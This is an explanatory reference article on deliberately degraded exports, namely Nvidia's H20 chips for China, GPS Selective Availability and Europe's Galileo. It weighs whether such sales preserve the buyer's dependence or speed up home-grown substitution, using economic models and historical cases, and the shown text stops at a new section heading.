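# Selling rivals deliberately weakened technology: does it preserve dependence or speed up substitution?

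## What does it mean to sell a rival a weakened product, and what is the seller after?

In July 2025 the United States government let Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, resume selling its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with fewer processing cores and slower connections than its standard chips, to comply with American export rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sale by pointing out that the H20 was only Nvidia's "4th best" chip. According to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia’s ‘4th best’* (2025), he wanted to keep "one step ahead of what they can build" so that Chinese companies would go on buying American chips and their developers would get "addicted" to American technology.

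The H20 is a degraded export, a version of a product that the seller deliberately weakens for foreign buyers and openly sells as weaker. Governments have taken a similar approach to satellite signals, encryption software, weapons, jet engines and fast computers. Many of these sales were driven by some version of Lutnick's hope that the weaker product will preserve the buyer's dependence, meaning its reliance on a supplier it could not replace quickly without serious loss. The opposing fear is that the sale will prompt indigenous substitution, in which the buyer replaces the import with something designed and made at home.

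### Where the term stops

Denial is refusing to sell the product in any version. In practice, a degraded export can become denial and then an export again without any change to the product. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for Nvidia's degraded H20 chip, and Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, said this had "effectively closed" the Chinese market. Three months later the administration promised the licences.

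Companies also weaken products for ordinary commercial reasons, as Deneckere and McAfee described in *Damaged Goods* (1996). In 1990 IBM released a cheaper laser printer that ran at half the speed of its standard one. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), the two were identical except for a few chips IBM had added to the cheaper one to slow it down. This let IBM sell to home users at a price they could afford while still charging busy offices more for speed.

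McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out when this is profitable. Suppose a customer values the full product at *v* and the weakened one at λ(*v*), and each costs *c* to make. Selling both versions is profitable if the ratio (λ(*v*) − *c*)/(*v* − *c*) falls as *v* rises, around the price a monopolist would charge for the full product alone. This means the weakening must remove a larger share of the product's value for the customers who would pay most. If everyone loses the same share, the seller does better offering only the full product.

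When a government weakens an export, the buyer cannot pay more to get the better version, whereas an office with a slow IBM printer can buy the fast one. The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026) reported that Lutnick told senators in April 2026 that the United States was not selling China its best chips "under any circumstance". A state that dislikes its slow chips has to put up with them, smuggle better ones, find another foreign supplier or build its own, so, unlike the office, it has a reason to become a competitor.

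This section does not cover secretly sabotaged goods. The buyer of a degraded export knows roughly what it is getting, whereas the buyer of a sabotaged product is deciding on false information, so its choice reveals little about whether weakened goods create dependence. However, a buyer may suspect that an openly weakened product has also been sabotaged. Some American policymakers have proposed "kill switches" that would let someone disable a chip remotely, and some people suspect that such switches already exist. NVIDIA flatly denies this in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A buyer who does not believe the denial has one more reason to want its own chips, even if the seller has been open about the chip's speed.

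### How sellers weaken a product

The most familiar way to weaken a product is to lower its performance. Officials usually control this with a performance threshold, a technical limit in export rules above which a product needs a licence or may not be sold. Any threshold has to be set relative to some benchmark. In one interview, Lutnick used both the seller's own range ("fourth best") and the buyer's ("one step ahead of what they can build").

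The two can give very different answers. In a letter to Lutnick that July, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, argued that officials should compare the H20 with what Chinese chipmakers could supply at a relevant scale, not with other American chips. By that measure the H20 was a strong product, especially in its memory. Huang has argued that what Nvidia may sell in China should improve as its technology does. This is a moving threshold, which officials raise over time to keep the export version a fixed distance behind the best. If the seller's industry advances quickly and the buyer's stalls, such a threshold keeps giving the buyer better products, whereas one tied to the buyer's own output would hardly move.

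Sellers can also leave out a feature, for instance by delivering an aircraft without a particular sensor. Or they can deliver the whole product and withhold what the buyer needs to maintain or alter it, such as spare parts, source code or software updates. Buyers of chip-design software depend heavily on this kind of support. Washington restricted such software for China in 2025 and lifted the restriction that July. Misra reported in *US Lifts Block on Chip Software, Ethane for China Rare Earths* that Synopsys, one of three suppliers that together hold more than 70% of the Chinese market, then expected to need three business days to restore access and support.

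A quantity cap limits the total sold without weakening each unit. It suits products that buyers can pool, such as chips, because many modest chips wired together can do much of the work of fewer good ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) combines a cap with a performance threshold. For each chip model, an exporter must certify that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what it ships to customers in the United States. A second letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had gone further, proposing to hold China's total AI computing power, including home-made chips, to 10% of America's.

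Finally, a seller can offer a service and keep the ability to reduce or switch it off, which gives the seller a very different kind of leverage over the buyer.

### Goods that work alone and services that do not

A chip keeps working after delivery even if the seller disapproves of how the buyer uses it. If Nvidia stops shipments, a Chinese data centre will find it harder to expand or replace failed parts, but it can keep running. By contrast, a user has access to a satellite navigation signal or an online AI model only as long as the provider keeps supplying it.

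In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it needed licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity* that companies and public bodies in countries allied to the United States lost access without notice and had no claim under their contracts. They conclude that the producing state can withdraw access to frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) within days, regardless of alliances.

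A service therefore gives its seller more leverage, meaning influence that comes from what the buyer would lose if supply stopped. It also makes it easier for the buyer to see how exposed it is. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing mainly with small and middle powers in mind, recommend several hedges, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once downloaded, such a model works without its maker, as a chip does.

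Many products fall between goods and services. A jet engine is a physical object, but it needs parts and maintenance for decades. A chip is a good when Nvidia ships it and a service when a data centre rents out time on it. American officials now treat selling and renting chips more alike. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China fall under a licence requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP had seen an advantage in renting, because Chinese customers would still get used to American technology while the cloud company could log their jobs and turn away military users.

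### What the seller wants

Four aims recur in the public arguments for these sales: limiting the military danger, earning revenue, preventing the buyer from building its own product, and keeping the ability to threaten the buyer later. Officials often claim several at once, even though these aims conflict.

A seller can reduce the military danger by weakening the product further, but the buyer then loses less by doing without it. The House Select Committee on the CCP wanted to sell China only chips that were at most marginally better than the best China could make at commercial scale. Such chips would give Chinese companies only a slight reason to prefer them. The committee argued that Chinese developers would still need American supply because Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 of them in 2025 by the Commerce Department's estimate. That argument holds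 as long as Huawei's output stays small.

Revenue gives the seller a reason to weaken its product less, since buyers pay more for stronger products. Nvidia said that it could have sold $8 billion of H20s in a single quarter if the government had not stopped it. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, JD Supra reports. A letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee warned that the H200 "risks powering the PRC's surveillance, censorship, and military applications". Permission to sell does not guarantee income, however. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after $2.4 billion of sales in the latest quarter, and had left Chinese data-centre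 revenue out of its forecast.

A seller that tries to keep a buyer from building its own version may strengthen the buyer in other areas. A chip good enough to take customers from Huawei is also good enough to help Chinese AI developers. The House Select Committee on the CCP says H20s directly enabled R1, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released for free. On this view, the United States protects its chipmakers' market while hurting its AI developers. Stating the aim of keeping a buyer dependent can also defeat it. OODA Loop, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that some senior Chinese leaders found Lutnick's "addicted" remark "insulting", and that the existing push away from foreign chips intensified afterwards.

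The last aim is to be able to threaten to cut off supply. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, called the control on the H20 "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where two rounds of trade talks were held, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). A month earlier he had denied to Congress that there was any quid pro quo. Washington used jet engines in the same way. In May 2025 it suspended some licences for engine sales to Comac, the Chinese state planemaker, reportedly in answer to Chinese limits on exports of critical minerals (Free Malaysia Today, *US suspends engine sales to Chinese planemaker Comac*, 2025). It let engine shipments resume in July as part of a deal on rare-earth magnets, according to Reuters' *GE Allowed to Resume Jet Engine Shipments to China* (2025).

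The threat had some force because Comac had no suitable Chinese engine. But each threat reminds the buyer why it should want another supplier, which undermines the seller's aim of keeping it dependent. The minerals dispute also showed that the buyer may have leverage over the seller.

### Two predictions

The strongest argument that selling preserves dependence is that a company able to buy a good-enough product today has little reason to wait for a worse one from a domestic maker. Its engineers write their software for the import, and every year of that work makes switching harder. The domestic maker lacks the customers whose money and complaints would help it improve, while the foreign seller spends its extra revenue on the next generation. Refusing to sell reverses these effects by giving the domestic maker a captive market. Nvidia's Huang has made this argument for years. EconoTimes'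 *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he was still warning in December 2026 that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. He has a commercial interest in the argument, though that does not make it wrong.

The case for substitution is that a seller who deliberately weakens a product shows publicly that it regards the buyer as a rival and may tighten the terms later. The buyer's government therefore has a reason to pay for a domestic replacement even when the import is cheaper and better. The weakened import keeps the country's industries running while the replacement matures, and the replacement only has to match the weakened version, which is much easier than matching the seller's best. Rhodium Group, a research firm, points out that an American plan to keep China dependent on American technology conflicts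 with China's own mission to shed that dependence.

Both accounts can be true for a while within one country, because companies and governments want different things. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei chips because the Chinese authorities insisted, but failed because of persistent technical problems. Without that pressure, it would presumably have stayed with Nvidia. Much therefore depends on whether the state can make companies use a worse domestic product for long enough to improve it.

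Advocates of denial reject the choice as posed. Lutnick assumed that the Chinese were "more than capable of building their own" chips, and argued that refusing to sell would only speed them up. Gordon Chang, a commentator on China, calls the premise false in The Hill's *Selling US-made AI chips to China sacrifices America’s global standing*. If China cannot make chips fit for training leading AI models, it already depends on American suppliers, and selling it weakened ones gives it computing power without increasing that dependence. The two sides probably differ most over how close the buyer is to making its own chips, which changes from year to year. The formal version of the argument also depends on this.

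### Three ideas for judging the outcome

Switching cost is the money, time and retraining needed to move from one supplier's product to another's. Lutnick had this in mind when he said that "developers are the key to technology" (Briefly, *Howard Lutnick says he's fine with Nvidia selling its 'fourth best'*). An engineer who has spent years writing programs for Nvidia chips has to learn new tools and rewrite code to use Huawei's. DeepSeek's trouble is an example of a high switching cost, although poor chips may explain part of it. Buyers bear most of this cost only once, so a country that has switched has much less reason to return, even if the seller later offers the full product.

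Foreign availability means that the buyer can get an equivalent product from another country. When it can, refusing to sell mostly gives the sale to a competitor, and a weakened version has to compete with someone else's full-strength one. The American rules partly account for this, with a clause on cases where a foreign-made item not subject to the licence requirement performs the same function. Bessent was also concerned that Huawei would become the alternative supplier for third countries. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that he did not want Huawei to have "a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

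The hardest of the three is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a different policy, such as full sale or denial. Suppose a country buys weakened chips for five years and then produces its own. The sales may have sped up the domestic chip, delayed it by several years, or made no difference because the government had already decided to build one. Sales figures alone are not enough to tell which happened, since a buyer can import heavily and fund a replacement at the same time.

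Researchers who have studied export controls more broadly disagree for much the same reason. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a review of historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" that Cold War controls had much effect on Soviet technology. It also cites a Brookings analysis arguing that controls on AI chips may be accelerating Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

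Denial is also incomplete in practice. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts, enough for several very large data centres, ended up in China anyway. A fair comparison of weakened sales with denial has to include the chips that China gets despite denial. Chang, who opposes the sales, accepts that Chinese buyers were already getting Nvidia chips on the black market, but objects that buying directly gets them more chips, sooner and at lower prices.

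## When should a weakened product delay a home-grown rival, and when should it hasten one?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a country could turn its partners' dependence on trade into political power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, summarises his account as one in which a large state steers commerce towards smaller partners and then exploits their dependence. The partners give way because losing the trade would hurt them far more than it would hurt the large state. Modern data fit this account. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) examines 36 decisions to start putting economic pressure on another country. The balance of economic power favoured the country that started the pressure in 32 of these cases, but it favoured only three of the nine countries that retaliated.

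On Hirschman's account, a seller that wanted only influence would offer its best product, cheaply and in large amounts, because the buyer would then lose the most if supply stopped. Weakening the product to limit the military danger reduces that loss, and with it the seller's influence. The seller also needs the buyer to depend on it more than it depends on the buyer, so a rival that can retaliate, as China did with its minerals, is harder to control than a small trading partner.

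### Weakened goods and would-be competitors

Companies that damage their own goods, as IBM did with its printer, want extra sales, not influence. Deneckere and McAfee concluded that this may leave everyone better off, since customers who buy the full version need not pay more than before. Making both versions from one design also keeps costs down. In McAfee's example, Sharp hid a control on one of its DVD players and so could sell two sets of features while still manufacturing on a large scale.

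Export versions bring similar savings because the seller has already paid to design the product. But a seller that sells to a rival state also has to keep its customer from becoming a competitor.

An established seller can discourage a newcomer by supplying the market so well, or so cheaply, that the newcomer could not expect to recover the cost of entering. Economists call this entry deterrence. It depends on what the newcomer expects to face after it has built its factory. A domestic manufacturer will struggle to raise money if investors believe good imports will keep arriving for ten years, but the same factory looks like a much better investment if they believe the seller's government may stop or downgrade the imports next year. Export controls can therefore undermine deterrence even while sales continue.

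Manufacturers learn by doing, reducing defects and costs as they produce more. Early orders are therefore especially important to a newcomer, and every order that goes to the import is practice the home maker does not get. This is a good reason to expect a degraded export to delay a rival, and the delay should be longest when the import arrives early and is clearly better than anything made at home. Weakening the import reduces this effect, because some customers will decide that its smaller lead does not justify its higher price and will give the home maker its first orders. A government can also give the home maker practice by ordering its agencies to buy the home product.

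### Networks that are hard to leave

Some products become more useful as more people use them, which can tie buyers to a supplier even when a competitor's product is as good. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain that global payment and data networks tend to run through a few central hubs because newcomers join where most others already are, and the hubs learn more from the extra traffic. A challenger has to offer something better and persuade many users to move at the same time.

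A government can use a hub to collect information from what passes through it (Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect") or to shut others out (their "chokepoint effect") if it has legal authority over the hub and institutions that can compel the companies involved. The United States and its allies could do both through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. The United States could also obtain data from American internet companies, but it had no institution that could make them cut other countries off.

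Dependence on degraded exports should last longer when users share software or standards than when each buyer uses the product alone. A weakened product can draw people into a network almost as well as the full one if it runs the same software. Lutnick was counting on this when he talked about developers. Farrell and Newman give oil as an example of the reverse, because its market is so diversified that no single point controls it.

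A state stays in even a strong network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and threats add to the drawbacks. Farrell and Newman say that Washington's decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from its suppliers appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. They accept that their theory does not precisely predict what a rival will do. It explains why leaving is expensive and why a state might still leave, but a seller cannot use it to predict when.

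### How threatened countries respond

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model mathematically what a threatened country should do. Their main example is finance. Banks in each country can use a global financial service controlled by a dominant state, or a service made at home. Both services improve as more banks use them, but only domestic banks use the home one.

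The model has three stages. Governments begin by setting taxes and subsidies on the two services. The dominant state then demands something from each foreign bank, such as a payment or a change in which services it uses, and threatens to cut off any bank that refuses. Finally the banks decide and do business. A bank accepts if

*V*(accept) − *T* ≥ *V*(refuse)

where *T* is the payment and *V* is the profit the bank would make in each case. The dominant state's power is the gap between the two values of *V* before it demands anything. It can widen the gap by making its own service more valuable or the home service less valuable. It therefore presses banks to use less of the home service, which makes that service worse for everyone who might fall back on it.

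A government that foresees this expects the dominant state to take the whole gap, leaving the country's banks with only what they could have earned from the home service alone. Using the foreign service brings the country no net gain and holds back the home one, so the government's best policy is to subsidise the home service and block the foreign one completely. When every government does this, the dominant state loses all its power, and every country is worse off than if there had been no threats. Clayton and colleagues describe this as a stark result of a deliberately simple model. In their general version, countries still move away from what the dominant state controls, but need not cut it off entirely.

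The dominant state can avoid this outcome by committing in advance to take only a small share of the gains. Other countries then keep using its service, and both sides do better. Washington's stop-start treatment of the H20 was close to the opposite of such a commitment.

Power also grows disproportionately as a supplier approaches complete control. Clayton and colleagues say there is a large difference between controlling 95% of an input and controlling 85%, because the extra 10% available from other suppliers gives a medium-sized economy a workable alternative. A buyer may therefore not need to replace most of its imports, since a small home industry that can supply essential users, even at a high price, removes much of the threat. A seller that weakens its product enough for such an industry to survive could lose a larger share of its leverage than of its sales.

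Countries have other defences besides replacing the import. In *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), a country sets a target for its trade surplus in strategic goods, chosen to prevent a rival from coercing it while restricting trade as little as possible. By the same logic, a buyer could keep importing one product while building strength in another that the seller needs.

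### A small model of leverage

The following model combines these mechanisms. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *q*ₘ be the quality of the import, in whatever version the seller allows, and *q*ₕ the quality of the buyer's best home product. *V* is what a product of a given quality is worth to the buyer. The seller's leverage is

*L* = *V*(*q*ₘ) − *V*(*q*ₕ)

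or the value the buyer would lose if it had to fall back on its own product.

A company also considers the price, *P*. It buys the import while

*V*(*q*ₘ) − *P*ₘ > *V*(*q*ₕ) − *P*ₕ

which means that the import's lead must be worth more than its extra cost. This creates a conflict between earning money and holding power. If the seller charges the full value of its lead, the company loses nothing by switching, and a threat to stop supply will not worry it.

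A state decides on different grounds. It funds a substitute when

*pL* + *G* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a cut-off, *G* is the industrial gain from having the industry at home and *C* is the cost of the programme.

Weakening the product lowers *L* immediately and opens a market for home firms, which now have a smaller lead to overcome. It also raises *p*, because the buyer has seen that the seller is willing to restrict it. These changes have opposite effects on the state's incentive to develop a substitute, since a smaller *L* means it has less to lose from a cut-off, while a higher *p* means a cut-off is more likely.

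Suppose the full product is worth 80, the export version 60 and the home product 30, so that weakening cuts *L* from 50 to 30. Let *G* be 4 and *C* be 10. With the full product on sale and a 10% chance of a cut-off, the state does not fund a substitute, because 5 + 4 is less than 10. If the state still sees a 10% risk after the product is weakened, the sum falls to 3 + 4 and the case for a substitute is weaker. But if the weakening convinces the state that the risk is 25%, the sum rises to 7.5 + 4 and the state funds the substitute. A restriction that looks settled could therefore delay substitution, while one that looks like the first of several could hasten it. Weakening may also reduce *C*, since the home industry only has to reach 60 to replace the import.

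How long the leverage lasts depends on how quickly each product improves. In the table, the export version starts at 60 and the home product at 30.

| | Home product gains 5 a year, export version fixed | Home product gains 10 a year, export version fixed | Home product gains 10 a year, export version gains 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import's lead at the start | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Lead after 3 years | 15 | 0 | 24 |
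| Years until the lead is gone | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Years until companies switch, if the import costs 10 more | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Quality of the export version when the lead ends | 60 | 60 | 180 |

If the buyer's home industry improves by 10 points a year, improving the export version by 8 points a year extends the seller's leverage from three years to 15. But by the end, the seller is supplying a product three times as good as the original. The export version gives leverage only while it is better than what the buyer can make, which also makes it useful to the buyer.

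The same arithmetic applies to denial. A seller that denies the product has no supply to cut off, so it gets no leverage from it, and buyers have to use the home version from the start. Suppose the home product would gain 5 points a year alongside the weakened import, and denial doubles this to 10 by giving the home maker every customer. The home product then reaches 60 in three years instead of six. Buyers have a worse product than under the weakened sale for the first three years and a better one afterwards. By the end of year six, the early losses and later gains cancel out, and the buyer's industry is 30 points further ahead. If denial does not change the pace, buyers are worse off for all six years and end up no further ahead.

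The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Switching costs would keep companies with the import for longer than the table shows. A cap on quantity would make some switch sooner, because customers who could not get the import would have to buy domestically. Smuggling would make denial more like selling a small quantity at a high price.

### Why companies switch later than their governments want

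Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, show that companies and their governments can disagree about economics as well as about security. In their example, the United States threatens a small European country with an export control to make the country abandon Huawei's equipment, which becomes more useful as more companies adopt it. Each company considers only its own cost of giving up the equipment. A government would also count the cost to the remaining companies, because each departure makes the equipment less attractive to them and so makes them easier to pressure.

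The same reasoning applies if a home-made substitute takes the place of Huawei's equipment. A company that buys the import ignores the practice its order would have given the home maker. The state takes that practice into account, so it wants companies to switch earlier than they would choose to. In the table's first example, companies facing an import that costs 10 points more switch in year four. A state that wants them to switch in year two has to subsidise the home product, buy it for its own agencies or restrict the import.

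This gives the seller a reason to deal directly with companies. Clayton and colleagues find that the more an alternative gains from wide use, the more a dominant state prefers to pressure firms instead of their government. They assume a passive government that does not prepare for coercion, which they admit is "not innocuous". That assumption fits a small importer without industrial ambitions better than a rival that already subsidises its own producers. When the buyer's government is active, strong private demand for the import is a poor guide to how long purchases will continue, because the state can overrule its companies.

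### Telling the predictions apart

The date a state decided to fund its substitute is often the most useful fact about a case. If it committed the money before the seller weakened the product, the weakening did not start the programme, though it may have sped it up or slowed it down. A decision soon after a new restriction suggests that the restriction raised *p*. But governments in Clayton and colleagues' theory act before anyone threatens them, so an early start may also be a response to expected pressure. It therefore helps to know the reasons officials gave at the time.

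The import's share of the buying country's market shows whether companies still prefer it, but that share can change suddenly. In the model, companies keep buying the import while the domestic product improves, then stop once the import's lead no longer justifies its price. A seller with nearly the whole market in year three could have none of it by year five. The total share can also fall because the state has ordered its agencies to buy domestic products, so the share among customers who are free to choose is better evidence of companies' preferences.

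Neither measure settles how weakened sales compare with denial. David Baldwin, whose work since 1985 provided the standard framework for judging economic pressure, argued that such policies should be compared with the alternatives and with a counterfactual. According to *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026), his reason was that targets almost never comply in full. By this standard, a degraded export that delays a rival by four years has failed if denial would have delayed it by six at no greater cost, but not merely because the rival eventually succeeds. Nobody can observe the alternative. The closest evidence comes from a similar product that the seller refused to the same buyer, or from the same product refused to a similar buyer, but these cases usually differ in other ways too.

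The cases people study are also a biased sample. Governments publicise their home-made engines and computers, but few people write about programmes that failed, or that never began because the import was good enough. Someone who looked only at the successes would conclude that restrictions reliably produce substitutes, while looking only at loyal customers would lead to the opposite conclusion.

The best-known cases of weakened exports are probably famous partly because a substitute appeared, so they are likely to exaggerate how often weakening a product leads to one. *Economic Power in International Trade* avoids this kind of bias by comparing cases of coercion with all the relationships in which it could have happened. Very unequal trading relationships account for 71% of its coercion episodes but only 31% of all 3,160 pairs of the 80 economies studied. A similar test of weakened exports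 would need to include weakened products that prompted no substitute, as well as substitutes for products that nobody had restricted.

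## Did degrading the GPS signal keep other countries dependent on it?

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of at least 24 American satellites that broadcast precise time signals. A receiver that picks up four of them can calculate its position. The US Department of Defense spent more than $10 billion building the system for its own forces, but it also gave the world a free civilian signal. It deliberately made that signal less accurate for most of the 1990s under a policy called Selective Availability, which ended in May 2000.

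GPS was an unusual case of a degraded export because users don't pay for the signal, and American civilians received the same weakened version as foreigners. The US government had no sales of its own to protect, although American companies made much of the equipment. Its other aims still conflicted, because a less accurate signal was less useful for guiding an enemy's missiles but also gave other countries less reason to rely on GPS.

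### Weakening the signal and correcting it

A GPS receiver measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and converts that time into a distance. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the military introduced errors by varying the time on the satellites' clocks. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny clock error makes the receiver's calculated position noticeably wrong.

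With the errors added by Selective Availability, a civilian receiver was accurate to about 100 metres 95% of the time. Military receivers had encryption keys that let them remove the errors and reach about 21 metres. The official figure for civilian accuracy without the errors was around 30 metres, and recent measurements had ranged from 5 to 10 metres. Selective Availability therefore caused most of the gap between civilian and military accuracy.

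Users could close that gap with differential GPS. An operator places a reference receiver at a precisely surveyed point. The receiver compares its measured distances to the satellites with the distances calculated from its known position, and the operator broadcasts the differences. Nearby receivers use them to correct their own measurements. This removes the deliberate errors along with most natural ones, so a corrected civilian receiver could be more accurate than an uncorrected military one.

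American civil agencies built some of the largest correction services. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study by the research institute RAND for the White House, described a Coast Guard network of 50 stations, due for completion in 1996, that would give ships an accuracy of 1.5 metres up to 250 nautical miles from a beacon. The signals also carried inland, and together with the Army Corps of Engineers' network along the Mississippi they covered about two-thirds of the country. The Federal Aviation Administration was planning to send corrections to aircraft by satellite. Private companies already sold corrections over FM radio that were accurate to within five metres, and they complained that the free government services were unfair competition.

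In 2025, Weeden, a space-policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, described the FAA's project as one federal agency undoing another's programme. The FAA wanted safer and more efficient air traffic, while the Pentagon saw the agency's corrections to the GPS signal as a threat to national security.

Pentagon officials argued that the degradation was still worthwhile because an enemy would find it easier to use the plain civilian signal than to set up differential equipment, and American forces could jam or destroy correction stations in a war. The National Research Council's committee replied that anyone able to build GPS-guided weapons could also run a differential system, perhaps one that was hard to detect, and that weapons accurate to 100 metres could already do serious damage. The committee thought that if the United States needed to deny the signal to an enemy, it should jam the signal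 in the war zone, which would also defeat the corrections.

The policy also failed to serve its military purpose. American forces did not have enough military receivers, so they bought several thousand commercial ones during the 1991 Gulf War. Pace and colleagues note that Washington set the errors to zero in past conflicts so that its troops could use such receivers. Anyone else with a civilian receiver then got the better signal too, just when the degradation should have been most useful.

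A second restriction on GPS was much closer to an ordinary degraded export. American rules treated a receiver as a munition if it worked at speeds above 1,000 nautical miles per hour and altitudes above 60,000 feet, as a ballistic missile's receiver must. Manufacturers altered their civilian receivers to stop working beyond those limits and could then export them with few restrictions. The limits did not affect fishing fleets or surveyors, so they gave ordinary customers no reason to seek alternatives. Selective Availability, by contrast, reduced accuracy for every civilian user in order to hinder a few hostile ones.

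### Two studies from 1995

The National Research Council's committee recommended setting the deliberate errors to zero immediately and, after three years, giving up the ability to introduce them. It expected foreign users to see this as a gesture of good faith, which could "potentially forestall the development of rival satellite navigation systems". This was an early official argument that weakening a product hastens substitution, but the committee gave no evidence that any government was building a rival system because of the degradation.

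Pace and colleagues advised keeping Selective Availability for the time being. They doubted that it did much commercial harm, because falling receiver prices drove the market more than accuracy did. They concluded that competitors stayed out mainly because GPS was free. They cited estimates of $770 million to $1.4 billion for a replacement set of satellites, and calculated that a commercial investment of $100 million would need to bring in about $200 million a year. At that ratio, even the cheapest replacement would have needed around $1.5 billion a year from customers who could use GPS for free.

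One planned satellite communications business, which relied on GPS to keep its network's time, calculated that providing its own time source would delay the payback on its investment by about a year. It chose GPS and kept the alternative as a fallback. Pace and colleagues concluded that the main incentive for a competitor would be unstable American policy, by which they meant failing to maintain the satellites, charging fees, or encrypting the civilian signal.

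This was a good account of how companies would behave, but a poorer one of how governments would. Pace and colleagues thought that only Russia, Europe and Japan could both build and launch such a system, but China had approved one the year before. Their study also distinguished between space projects that countries undertake for profit and those they undertake for autonomy, which better explains why a government might build its own system. A free signal discourages projects undertaken for profit much more than those undertaken for autonomy.

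### The 1996 policy and the end of degradation

In March 1996 the Clinton administration issued the first national policy on GPS. The administration promised to end Selective Availability within ten years, giving the military time to develop ways to deny GPS to an enemy in a particular area. It also aimed to make GPS and American correction services the world's standard. Weeden describes the core idea as making GPS so accurate and reliable that everyone would use it.

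He also describes a security motive. If GPS became the world's main system, other countries might have no incentive to build their own, and everyone would rely on satellites that the US military controlled. Many American officials believed at the time that no other country would match the United States in space. Proposals to charge for GPS never got far because a fee could have given other countries a reason to compete.

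The military ended the degradation in May 2000, nearly six years before the deadline. Overnight, existing receivers became accurate to between 10 and 20 metres or better without modification. In September 2007 the government announced that it would buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the ability to degrade the signal in this way. This was a stronger commitment than a promise not to use that ability, because a later president could not simply turn the degradation back on.

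But the commitment covered only accuracy. *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson 2017), a staff paper for a congressional commission, quotes the official position that the military would develop "regional denial capabilities in lieu of global degradation". The 1996 policy made GPS more attractive to its users but didn't change who controlled it, so a government that worried about fighting the United States, or about fighting someone else against American wishes, still depended on a signal that the Pentagon could take away.

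### Europe wanted a share of the control

European governments had been interested in satellite navigation since the 1980s. Weeden reports that they explored taking part in GPS and creating an international system, and that the United States blocked both. In 1999 they started their own programme, Galileo, partly for sovereignty and partly to support Europe's space industry.

Galileo nearly stalled. AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes a letter of 1 December 2001 from Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, to the Belgian defence minister. European diplomats said that other defence ministries received identical letters, and a British minister later confirmed to UK Parliament (2002) that Wolfowitz had written to his department.

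Wolfowitz objected to the radio frequencies planned for Galileo. Its encrypted signal for government users would overlap the new American military signal, so the United States could not jam Galileo's signal without jamming its own. He asked the defence ministers to raise this with their transport ministers, who were due to discuss Galileo on 7 December.

At that meeting six countries, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, opposed releasing €450 million for Galileo's development (Dombey, 2001). Public accounts of the meeting did not mention the letter, so its influence on the vote is unclear. Later that month Loyola de Palacio, the European transport commissioner, said American pressure against the project had increased since the September 11 attacks.

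The letter said that acceptable solutions were possible, but many Europeans read it as an attempt to stop Galileo altogether. In a reply in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*, the European Commission said it had the impression that the United States mainly wanted to protect its world monopoly on secure navigation. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reported French President Jacques Chirac's warning that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned Galileo and other space projects. Weeden judges that American attempts to dissuade the Europeans instead strengthened support for the project.

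In 2004 the United States and Europe agreed that Europe would move its protected signal so that it no longer directly overlapped the American military signal, and that both would keep their civilian signals free and compatible. The Bush administration's GPS policy that December dropped the aim of controlling the world's navigation services. It called for American civilian signals that matched or exceeded foreign ones, and for continued dominance only in military navigation.

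The Europeans' complaints were about control, and Selective Availability had ended 19 months before Wolfowitz wrote. The Commission said the encrypted signal was meant partly to keep government services running if others lost access in a crisis. If the United States had wanted to prevent Galileo, offering joint management in the 1990s would probably have done more than improving the signal. Some European governments would still have wanted the industrial benefits, but the split vote of December 2001 suggests that the project could have lost its majority.

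### China asked why it should replace a free service

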